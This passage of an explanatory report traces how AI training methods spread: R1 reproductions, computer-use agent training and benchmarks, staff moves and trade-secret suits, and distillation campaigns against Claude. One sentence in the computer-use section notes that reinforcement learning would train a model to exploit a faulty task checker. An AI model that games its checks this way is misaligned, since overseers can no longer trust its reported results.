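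DeepSeek's experiments show why OpenAI had reason to worry about copying. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. One with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead gave the same pretrained model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A small developer with access to a reasoning model's full chain of thought can therefore skip the hardest part of the work. OpenAI had hidden its models' full chains of thought from rivals, but DeepSeek made R1's available to everyone under a license that permits training other models on them.

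### Reproducing R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights and an outline of its training, but not the data, the code or, at first, many of the settings. Zhang and colleagues reviewed what other groups achieved in roughly the first 100 days. Their survey covers both shortcuts and real reproductions, which produced very different scores. The models in the table all have 32 billion parameters and are built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

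| Model | How its developers trained it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | R1's solutions, 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| Light-R1 | R1's solutions, about 79,000 examples | 73.0% |
| OpenThoughts | R1's solutions, 114,000 examples | 68.0% |
| LIMO | 817 selected solutions from people and several models | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero method | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 48.1% |
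| DAPO | Reinforcement learning (modified GRPO) | 50.0% |
| VAPO | Reinforcement learning (modified PPO) | 60.4% |

The first three rows are distillation and give little evidence of whether anyone could rebuild R1 without using its outputs. The last three are closer to reproductions. Within about three months, other groups had matched or beaten DeepSeek's own result with reinforcement learning on a model of this size. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO and rewarded only correct answers, which confirms that neither GRPO nor a format reward was essential.

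Some researchers also found faults in GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. With four correct answers out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.50, but with one out of eight it is 0.33, so the second question counts about one and a half times as much. GRPO also divides by the length of each answer, which penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. Some of the growth in length during training might come from this rather than from better reasoning. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in a group of answers, and skips questions on which the answers are all right or all wrong.

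Much of the remaining work was preparing the data. Groups removed proofs and multiple-choice questions because a program can't reliably check whether the model deserved the reward. They also dropped problems the model always solved or never solved. The ones it never solved often contained errors. DAPO rewrote its 17,000 problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without misreading a formula.

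These results have limits. The open reinforcement learning projects stopped at 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, and most started from Alibaba's pretrained models, whose training data Alibaba hadn't published. Only two of the projects that fine-tuned on solutions described proper checks for test questions in their training data. One of the two, Light-R1, found questions from MATH-500, another common test, in several of the other projects' datasets. Larger companies did better with their own models. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 scored 86.7%, both within three and a half months of R1, but neither company released its training data.

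Open developers know more in 2026 than they did then. DeepSeek's revised paper gives the learning rates, group sizes and other settings that the first groups had to guess. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, which includes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, along with its data, code and intermediate versions. The model has far fewer parameters than R1 in total but uses nearly as many for each token. Anyone with enough chips can now follow a complete recipe for a reasoning model from pretraining onward, although R1's own training data is still secret.

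## Computer use and agent training

DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with known answers, so a program could check the model's answers quickly. Training a model to operate a computer also requires a computer for it to practice on and a way to check what it did. If these practice environments and checks spread more slowly than ideas, a developer might keep a lead in computer use longer than OpenAI kept its lead in reasoning.

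### From screenshot to click

A computer-use model works in a loop. Software gives the model a screenshot, the model writes an action such as "click 640 pixels across and 310 down", and the software carries it out and takes another screenshot. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 kinds of action, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and declaring the task finished. A model that works through a task this way is called an agent.

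Training often starts with human demonstrations. For OpenCUA, people installed a recorder on their own computers and carried out tasks that took 18.6 steps on average. A raw recording contains thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so the team's software merged them into a few meaningful actions and paired each one with a screenshot. For clicks, it used a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a screenshot from the moment of the click would have revealed the answer by showing the pointer already on the right button.

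Copying people's actions hardly worked by itself. A model trained on about 27,000 recorded demonstrations completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday jobs on a real desktop. The recordings showed where people clicked but not why. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning behind each step and note any earlier mistakes. With this and other changes, a model trained on the same number of demonstrations reached 18.5%.

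ByteDance got the reasoning from people instead. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the company's annotators spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, because they couldn't reconstruct those thoughts afterward. Some were experts, and others were beginners whose trial and error showed how to handle an unfamiliar program.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times on virtual machines, simulated computers that run on a server and can return to the same starting point. A program then inspects the result, for example by checking whether a spreadsheet contains the right total. The algorithms are close relatives of those behind reasoning models. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, used one called GSPO, which compares attempts within a group by the same formula as DeepSeek's GRPO. It measures how much the model has changed by

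*ρ = (p_new / p_old)^(1/n)*

where *p_new* and *p_old* are the probabilities of the whole attempt under the new and old models, and *n* is its length in tokens. If each of 10,000 tokens becomes 0.01% more likely, the attempt as a whole becomes 2.7 times as likely, but *ρ* is only 1.0001. Long attempts therefore don't hit the limit on changes just because they are long.

### Why practice environments are hard to copy

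Anyone can copy that formula from a paper. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang and colleagues call the bottleneck "structural rather than algorithmic". A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer, but a computer task needs an instruction, a computer in the right starting state and a program that checks the outcome, and all three must match. An expert takes hours to prepare one by hand. At two hours each, CUA-Gym's 32,112 tasks would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

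Real websites are poor places to train agents because they require logins, limit visits and can't be reset. CUA-Gym therefore includes 94 imitation web applications alongside 16 desktop programs. An imitation mail program can support many tasks because it can start with an empty inbox, a project deadline or a large backlog.

The checking programs are easy to get wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route. If the program checks only the places along the way, a driving route also passes, and reinforcement learning would train the model to exploit the error.

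CUA-Gym used AI coding agents for most of this work. One agent built the starting state and a correctly finished state, and another wrote the checker without seeing the first agent's scripts. An agent that did both jobs tended to check its own procedure instead of the result. Other models then voted on each task, and trial runs confirmed that it was solvable.

Expanding training from 10 environments to 80 also brought gains that more attempts in the same environments couldn't match, so a rival with only a few environments can't make up for the shortage by training longer.

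Running the training systems takes further work. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 on several thousand virtual machines and describes such systems as fragile and prone to crashes. Alibaba's *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports using nearly 100,000 virtual processors and 40,000 checkable tasks. Companies can rent ordinary processors like these, but they still have to build the software that keeps them all working.

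Software engineering tasks are easier to collect than computer-use tasks, and *CUA-Gym* reports that computer-use datasets are orders of magnitude smaller. Some training seems to carry over between the two. With access to a terminal, UI-TARS-2 solved 68.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. That score doesn't isolate the effect of computer-use training, because ByteDance also trained the model on all the post-training data from an earlier reasoning model.

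### Closed releases and open followers

Anthropic released computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says teaching Claude to count pixels accurately was critical. The company trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly it learned to use others. The work took a great deal of trial and error. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model of its kind and 70% to 75% for people. PPC Land's *Claude introduces computer use capability in public beta* also lists a score of 22.0% when Claude could take more steps.

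OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on January 23, 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model behind it combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and that it scored 38.1% on the OSWorld benchmark. Both companies explained the general idea but kept their practice tasks and training details private.

ByteDance released its first open-weight UI-TARS models that same month, so it couldn't have copied Operator. Starting after Anthropic's announcement would have left it only three months, so ByteDance had probably been working toward the same goal independently.

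OpenCUA followed in August 2025 with its data, recording tool, code and models. It was close to a complete public recipe, but its developers trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on 41,428 demonstrations and released only 22,625. Moonshot AI had supplied the demonstrations on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and allowed the release of about 5,000 of the 20,000 used. The Ubuntu demonstrations matter most for OSWorld, because models trained on Ubuntu do better on it. Claude wrote the reasoning in the training data, so OpenCUA was partly distilled from Claude.

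Microsoft's *Fara-7B* (November 2025) showed that a small model could do well on web tasks. The model scored 38.4% on WebTailBench, compared with 25.7% for OpenAI's computer-use model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, worked only with text, so it couldn't read screenshots. By May 2026, its successor Kimi K2.6 could operate a desktop about as well as some closed models on short tasks.

Large public collections of tasks for reinforcement learning came later. Most of those listed in *RecreationWorld* (2026) date from 2026, though it also cites ComputerRL, a 2025 project that trained agents on desktops with both screen and software access. CUA-Gym, from May 2026, raised the OSWorld-Verified score of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 62.2% to 72.6%, and that of a 35-billion-parameter version from 54.5% to 62.1%. Some of this gain may have come from distillation, because the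 developers first trained the models on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In July, *SCALECUA* (2026) added more than 24,000 generated tasks, about 3,000 of them good enough for its reinforcement learning, and published its code, models and data.

### Comparing models on OSWorld

OSWorld's maintainers later fixed tasks that had outdated software, faulty checkers or unclear instructions, and called the result OSWorld-Verified. The revised *OpenCUA* paper gives scores on this version at three step limits, which allows a fairer comparison than the companies' own announcements do.

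| Model | Released | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator model | January 2025 | 26.0% | 31.3% | 31.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B (open) | January 2025 | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B (open) | August 2025 | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B (open) | after August 2025 | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | not given | not given | 61.4% |

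UI-TARS was two to six points behind OpenAI's model in January 2025. Seven months later, OpenCUA-32B passed OpenAI's model on OSWorld at every step limit, but by then Claude Sonnet 4 was ahead of both. OpenCUA-72B roughly caught up with Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.5 scored 16 points higher. The XLANG Lab maintains OSWorld and helped build OpenCUA, so a test by an outside group would be more convincing.

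Scores from different versions of OSWorld can't be compared. On OSWorld-Verified, OpenCUA-32B scored 34.8% and OpenAI's model scored 31.4%. OpenAI's model had scored 38.1% in OpenAI's own test on the original OSWorld, but that doesn't show it was ahead of OpenCUA-32B. The tasks had changed between versions, and OpenAI may have allowed more steps, since it reported that the score rose with the step limit.

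Benchmark scores also depend on which tools a model can use and which tasks are included. *CUA-Universe* (2026) tested a model on 244 OSWorld tasks, excluding those that involved several applications. With command-line access as well as the screen, the model completed 41 more tasks, a gain of 17 percentage points without further training. Tool access also makes UI-TARS-2's 47.5% on OSWorld harder to interpret, because ByteDance let it use tools beyond the mouse and keyboard.

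Chance also affects the results. A small OpenCUA model completed about 20% of the tasks on a single try and 39% at least once in 16 tries, even with the setting that normally removes randomness from its answers. Tiny differences, such as the date on the machine, could change the outcome. A gap of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### Longer tasks

By May 2026, OSWorld-Verified no longer separated the leading models well. Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1%, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. But the original OSWorld tasks are short, taking a person about two minutes each.

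OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark released in June 2026, has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, and a new email changes the task partway through. The benchmark's full-completion score counts only tasks in which the agent gets everything right, while its partial score gives credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task.

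| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, full completion | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |

The OSWorld 2.0 scores come from runs of up to 500 steps, with one action per step. Kimi matched Sonnet on short tasks but got only about half Sonnet's score on long ones. Some open models had similarly fallen behind on very long texts. Part of Kimi's deficit may be due to using less computing, since it used $6.60 worth per task and Sonnet used $22.30.

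In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest full-completion score, 20.6%, and a partial-credit score of 54.8% when allowed to take several actions per step. Two months later, *Qwen-CUA* reported 21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial credit for the largest version of Alibaba's model. These are Alibaba's own results, but they suggest that a large company could come close to the June leader fairly quickly.

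### Clicking and coding

Meanwhile, developers were giving agents more than a mouse and keyboard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, let its agent run commands inside the test machine, while most of the official OSWorld 2.0 baselines relied on the screen.

*OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The Alibaba team tested eight models on the 82 tasks that don't need the internet in a revised OSWorld 2.0. Each model first used only the screen, then a setup in which it could also write programs, run commands and decide when to look at the screen. The table shows results for four of the models. These scores aren't comparable with those from June because the tasks and conditions differ.

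| Model | Full, screen only | Full, with code | Partial, screen only | Partial, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.6% | 46.3% | 67.1% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 36.6% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 15.9% | 22.0% | 40.7% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 8.5% | 26.8% | 28.0% | 57.7% |

DeepSeek's model gained the most of these four. Its partial score rose from 28.0% to 50.9% when it could use commands as well as the screen, and to 57.7% with the complete setup. It could already program well, so it probably needed less practice with menus and buttons once it could use code for much of the work. A rival that lacks one ingredient can sometimes reach the same result another way.

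The closed models still led clearly. With code, Astra's lead over Kimi K3 shrank from 26 points to 17 in partial credit but grew from 21 points to 24 in full completion. Kimi got further on many tasks without finishing them.

### Which ingredient was slow

Neither company's announcement says when it began work on computer use, so only the delays from release are known.

| What became available elsewhere | Date | Months after Claude's computer use | Months after Operator |
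|---|---|---|---|
| A working open-weight system (UI-TARS) | January 2025 | 3 | 0 |
| A largely public recipe, and better scores than Operator's model (OpenCUA) | August 2025 | 10 | 7 |
| A detailed account of large-scale reinforcement learning (UI-TARS-2) | September 2025 | 11 | 8 |
| More than 30,000 checkable practice tasks (CUA-Gym) | May 2026 | 19 | 16 |

The idea was available to rivals almost immediately, and the algorithms needed only modest changes. Demonstrations took longer to gather, and large public collections of checkable tasks took longest. DeepSeek needed four months to match o1 in mathematics, while OpenCUA needed seven months to surpass the model behind Operator. The need for special data and environments therefore seems to delay rivals by months rather than years, at least for short tasks.

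Secrecy probably explains only part of this delay. A full description of Operator's training would have helped rivals choose a method, but they would still have had to build the tasks unless OpenAI released them too. The shortage also affected universities more than large companies. ByteDance had its thousands of virtual machines running within eight months of Operator's release, long before comparable task collections became public.

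Coding agents now make short tasks much cheaper to produce, but long ones still need people. The XLANG Lab tried having a language model propose workflows for OSWorld 2.0, but the proposals had unrealistic files, unrelated steps and loopholes in the scoring. The lab's own trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks.

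## How methods leave a laboratory

A rival that matches a closed model may have worked out the method itself, hired someone who knew it, heard about it through an employee's friend, stolen it, or trained on the model's answers. Outsiders usually know roughly when a rival succeeded, but they seldom know how.

### Which leaks look easy

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND listed 44 ways to obtain a secret method without permission. They took most of them from an earlier RAND study of how to protect model weights, and added six that apply specifically to methods. They then asked 20 experts which were feasible for five classes of adversary. The classes ranged from roughly one person with several days and $1,000 to a leading state with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

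The experts thought even the weakest class of adversary could exploit several kinds of leak, including those through former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These leaks take little skill to exploit because they result from failures by people or procedures. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away in conversation or in a conference talk. A company's own AI tools are a newer concern, since a coding assistant that can read all the code might reveal one team's method to another.

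These ratings are opinions about what could happen, not a count of what has happened. Only one of the participants was an expert in AI research, while three specialized in spying through human contacts, which may have influenced what the group worried about. The experts also disagreed about whether the strictest protection was worth having. At RAND's highest security level, researchers could work on secret methods only at approved sites, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Even those who favored strong security generally accepted that it would greatly reduce productivity.

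### People who change jobs

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Author lists on published papers show that Anthropic's staff included people who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, which makes this one of the best-documented cases of know-how moving between laboratories. But OpenAI had already published the main steps of RLHF, so the case doesn't show that a secret moved with them.

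In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, reportedly offering some of them very large pay packages. We can't tell from the offers whether Meta was paying for what the researchers knew about their old employers' methods or for the work they could do next. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, would say that the future work is worth more.

The lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against OpenAI in September 2025 shows how hard it is to prove that secrets moved between companies. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Eight employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI said two of them had stolen its code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but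 it didn't say that the recruiter had told them to.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026. At that stage, an American court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Lin found they wouldn't, because "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (NC Lawyers Weekly, 2026). xAI had alleged no facts to show that OpenAI induced the thefts, or that the former xAI employees used any stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI.

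After dismissing xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI, Judge Lin gave xAI three weeks to revise it. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she replied that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). By June the claim concerned only one former senior engineer, Xuechen Li. Reuters reported in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that xAI failed to show that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal confidential information about xAI's Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Lin dismissed the case on June 15 and didn't allow xAI to revise it again. She reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit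 Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Some know-how may still have reached OpenAI despite the ruling. If the case had gone further, xAI could have demanded internal OpenAI documents that might have shown what the new employees contributed, but it needed some of that evidence to get past the first stage. A laboratory that suspects a rival of getting its secrets by hiring its staff will often have the same problem.

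### Talk, papers and theft

Informal talk leaves even less evidence. The best-known example is the claim that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, which several well-connected people repeated in June 2023. Their statements show that the information was going around, but not that any developer used it.

Methods that spread through published papers are the easiest to trace because developers cite the papers. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both relied heavily on methods that other organizations had published. Spread through products is harder to trace, but DeepSeek's R1 is a strong example. It followed o1's public results by four months and used methods that were mostly public already. Both routes are legal and cheap, and they can account for much of the spread described so far.

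There is little public evidence of rivals using stolen training methods. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files he took dealt mainly with the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, and the verdict doesn't show that anyone built a better model with them. But some wartime espionage stayed secret for years, and a successful theft of training methods might never become public, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare.

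### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is much better documented, although most of the evidence comes from companies that say rivals copied their models. In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on February 12, 2026, OpenAI complained that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese developers no longer just collected models' written reasoning, but also generated training data, cleaned it on a large scale and used a form of reinforcement learning. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google made similar accusations that month.

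Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own services.

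In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
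| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records. It also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges for training.

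The totals cover different periods and don't measure how much each company learned. Most of Zhipu's exchanges, for example, went toward cleaning up material it had already collected. But the amounts are large enough to matter. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples generated by R1 to make much smaller models good at reasoning. Alibaba's total is almost 190 times that, although a single exchange may be one step in a long task.

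*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak, because a company can send a rival's model millions of queries and still owe most of its model's ability to its own work.

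The advisory's dates are also confusing. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the first R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but in that case much of the list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek made the original R1.

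### What the answers reveal

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its behavior, such as how it plans a task, uses tools or writes code. If the answers include the full reasoning, the new model can also learn to imitate how problems are worked out. OpenAI and Anthropic now show users only a summary of the reasoning, but Anthropic says several companies found ways to extract Claude's full reasoning. It also says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. The 2023 Berkeley study, in which small models picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability, is therefore a poor guide to distillation on this scale.

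A model's answers don't contain its training recipe. A correct proof looks the same whatever data, rewards and learning rate were used to train the model that wrote it. A company that has only the answers can approach the current model's ability, but has to collect more when a better model comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, for example, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

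Still, a strong model can provide some of what a training method requires. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot's requests covered computer use. In the later cases, Zhipu had Claude write practice tasks, Xiaomi had it reconstruct software environments from records of coding sessions, and Alibaba used it to help develop its own training environments. Tasks and environments were the slowest part of computer-use training to spread, so this kind of help could save a rival months without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. A rival's quick success on a benchmark may therefore overstate how fast the originator's method has spread.

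### The accused companies and the law

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. The six companies in the government advisory didn't immediately comment either, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It argued that the accusers had ignored how soon Chinese models came out after American ones. A short gap leaves less time to distill the newest American model, but fine-tuning is quick, and a company can collect answers from older models for months beforehand.

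The ministry also said that many American companies distill Chinese models, and there is some support for this. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot gives away Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need fraudulent accounts to use it.

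*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that most leading closed developers forbid distillation in their terms of use. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. A company that distills Claude is therefore breaking a contract, and using stolen payment cards is a crime whatever the purpose. American export law offers less protection. Kevin Wolf, a former official in charge of export controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. A bill in Congress on remote access by foreign companies was still in committee in June.

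New rules might not achieve much. Uren points out that the resellers who provide access to Claude in China also serve students, programmers and hobbyists, so they would stay in business even if AI companies stopped buying. He also notes that the American government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

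### Telling rediscovery from copying

Dates can rule out a particular source for a method. DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1-preview, so it can't have learned the algorithm from that announcement. Dates can also be evidence of independent discovery, as when a hobbyist posted position interpolation online before Meta published it. But if a rival succeeds soon after the originator, the rival may have copied the method, or both may have built on the same public papers and new chips.

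Differences in detail are another clue to how a method spread. The slightly different formulas behind R1 and Kimi k1.5, for example, make it less likely that one company copied the other's code, but they don't rule out a shared tip. Shared details don't prove copying either, because two teams may independently make the same sensible choice.

The value of a clue depends on how much more likely it is if the rival copied than if it didn't. In odds form,

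*odds after = odds before × P(clue | copied) / P(clue | independent)*

Suppose copying and independent discovery seem equally likely at first, and both models have eight experts per layer. If 60% of copiers and 40% of independent developers would use eight, copiers are 1.5 times as likely to do so, and the probability of copying rises only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose both models instead contain the same odd mistake, which 30% of copiers would repeat but only 1% of independent developers would make. Copiers are then 30 times as likely to have it, and the probability rises from 50% to 97%. These percentages are invented, but they show why investigators should look for shared mistakes, since independent developers are less likely to make the same mistake than to arrive at the same good idea.

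Published intermediate steps can also help show whether a company developed a method independently. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes failed attempts that a company with OpenAI's full recipe would have had little reason to make. Those attempts are good evidence that DeepSeek did much of the work itself, though a company chooses what to publish, and a paper rarely mentions a tip from a friend or a new employee.

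Rivals often copy the decision about what to try but rediscover the method themselves. They learn from a product or a rumor that something works, then spend months working out how, as DeepSeek probably did with o1. Investigators would need a rival's internal records to tell copying from rediscovery, and for distillation they would also need its training data. Anthropic can count the answers that Claude gave, but only the companies that received them know which ones they trained on and how much their models improved as a result.

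## How much of a lead comes from technique and how much from compute

No matter how a method reaches rivals, its originator loses only the advantage the method gave. That advantage is hard to measure because the companies with the best methods usually also have the most chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), at MIT, tried to separate the effects of methods and compute statistically in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected test scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

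### Separating compute from technique

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Mertens and colleagues fitted them with a regression, a formula whose constants match the data as closely as possible:

*ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 log₁₀C + period + developer + remainder*

Here *y* is the score after a correction for lucky guesses, *C* is training compute (*6ND*), and *a* is a constant. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Models are grouped into three release periods of about a year each, and all models in a period share the same period term. All models from one company share the same developer term. The remainder is specific to each model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%.

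Any of the other terms can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

*M = 10^(effect / 0.79)*

The last period's effect is 0.69 higher than the first's, so *M* is 10^0.88, or 7.5. A developer in early 2023 therefore needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. This is the gain from progress that developers shared. Differences between developers are larger, and the most efficient company got 61 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer. Among models from the same company, the one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th.

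At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. Their figures are 77% for Llama 2 70B, which they treat as the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These percentages are hard to interpret because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero, so the share depends on the starting point chosen. The change from one model to another doesn't depend on that choice. The table shows this change in log-odds, first for the best model and then for the smallest major-developer model that scored at least 15%.

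| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 scored 85%, up from 30% for Llama 2 70B, and its roughly 5,000 times greater compute was more than enough to explain the rise. Minitron did slightly better than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. About half of that saving came from progress shared across developers and half from the developer's own technique.

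### Problems with the estimates

Llama 2 70B is a strange starting point. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and Epoch AI rates GPT-4 much higher on its index of general ability (126 against 113). Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The study's figure for GPT-4.5 is about 190 times that, whereas it is 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. Much of the apparent growth in compute is therefore the difference in compute between Meta's and OpenAI's models in 2023.

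The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is also an outside estimate. It is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a later model. Mistakes like this matter because the effect of technique in the regression is whatever compute doesn't explain. If an estimate of a model's compute is ten times too high, the model looks ten times less efficient than it is, which hides the "secret sauce" the study was designed to detect.

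The results for the closed developers are imprecise anyway. The table gives developer effects relative to small developers.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

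The standard error for OpenAI is 0.69, so the 95% confidence interval for its efficiency runs from a fifth of a small developer's to more than 500 times as high. We can't tell from the study whether OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have better methods than other developers, although people argue most about these three companies' secrets.

The estimates for Nvidia and Microsoft are the most precise, but the companies' advantage may not be technique in the ordinary sense. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models, along with engineering skill, as part of a company's secret sauce. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one to imitate the original. The *6ND* formula doesn't count the compute used to train the larger models, so part of the 61-fold advantage comes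 from that compute.

The value of compute also seems to depend on the size of the model. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5-point rise, or two thirds. Shared progress, at 0.8, would cover nearly all the rest. By this rough calculation, based on only 61 models, technique plays a much bigger part at the frontier than it does in the headline result.

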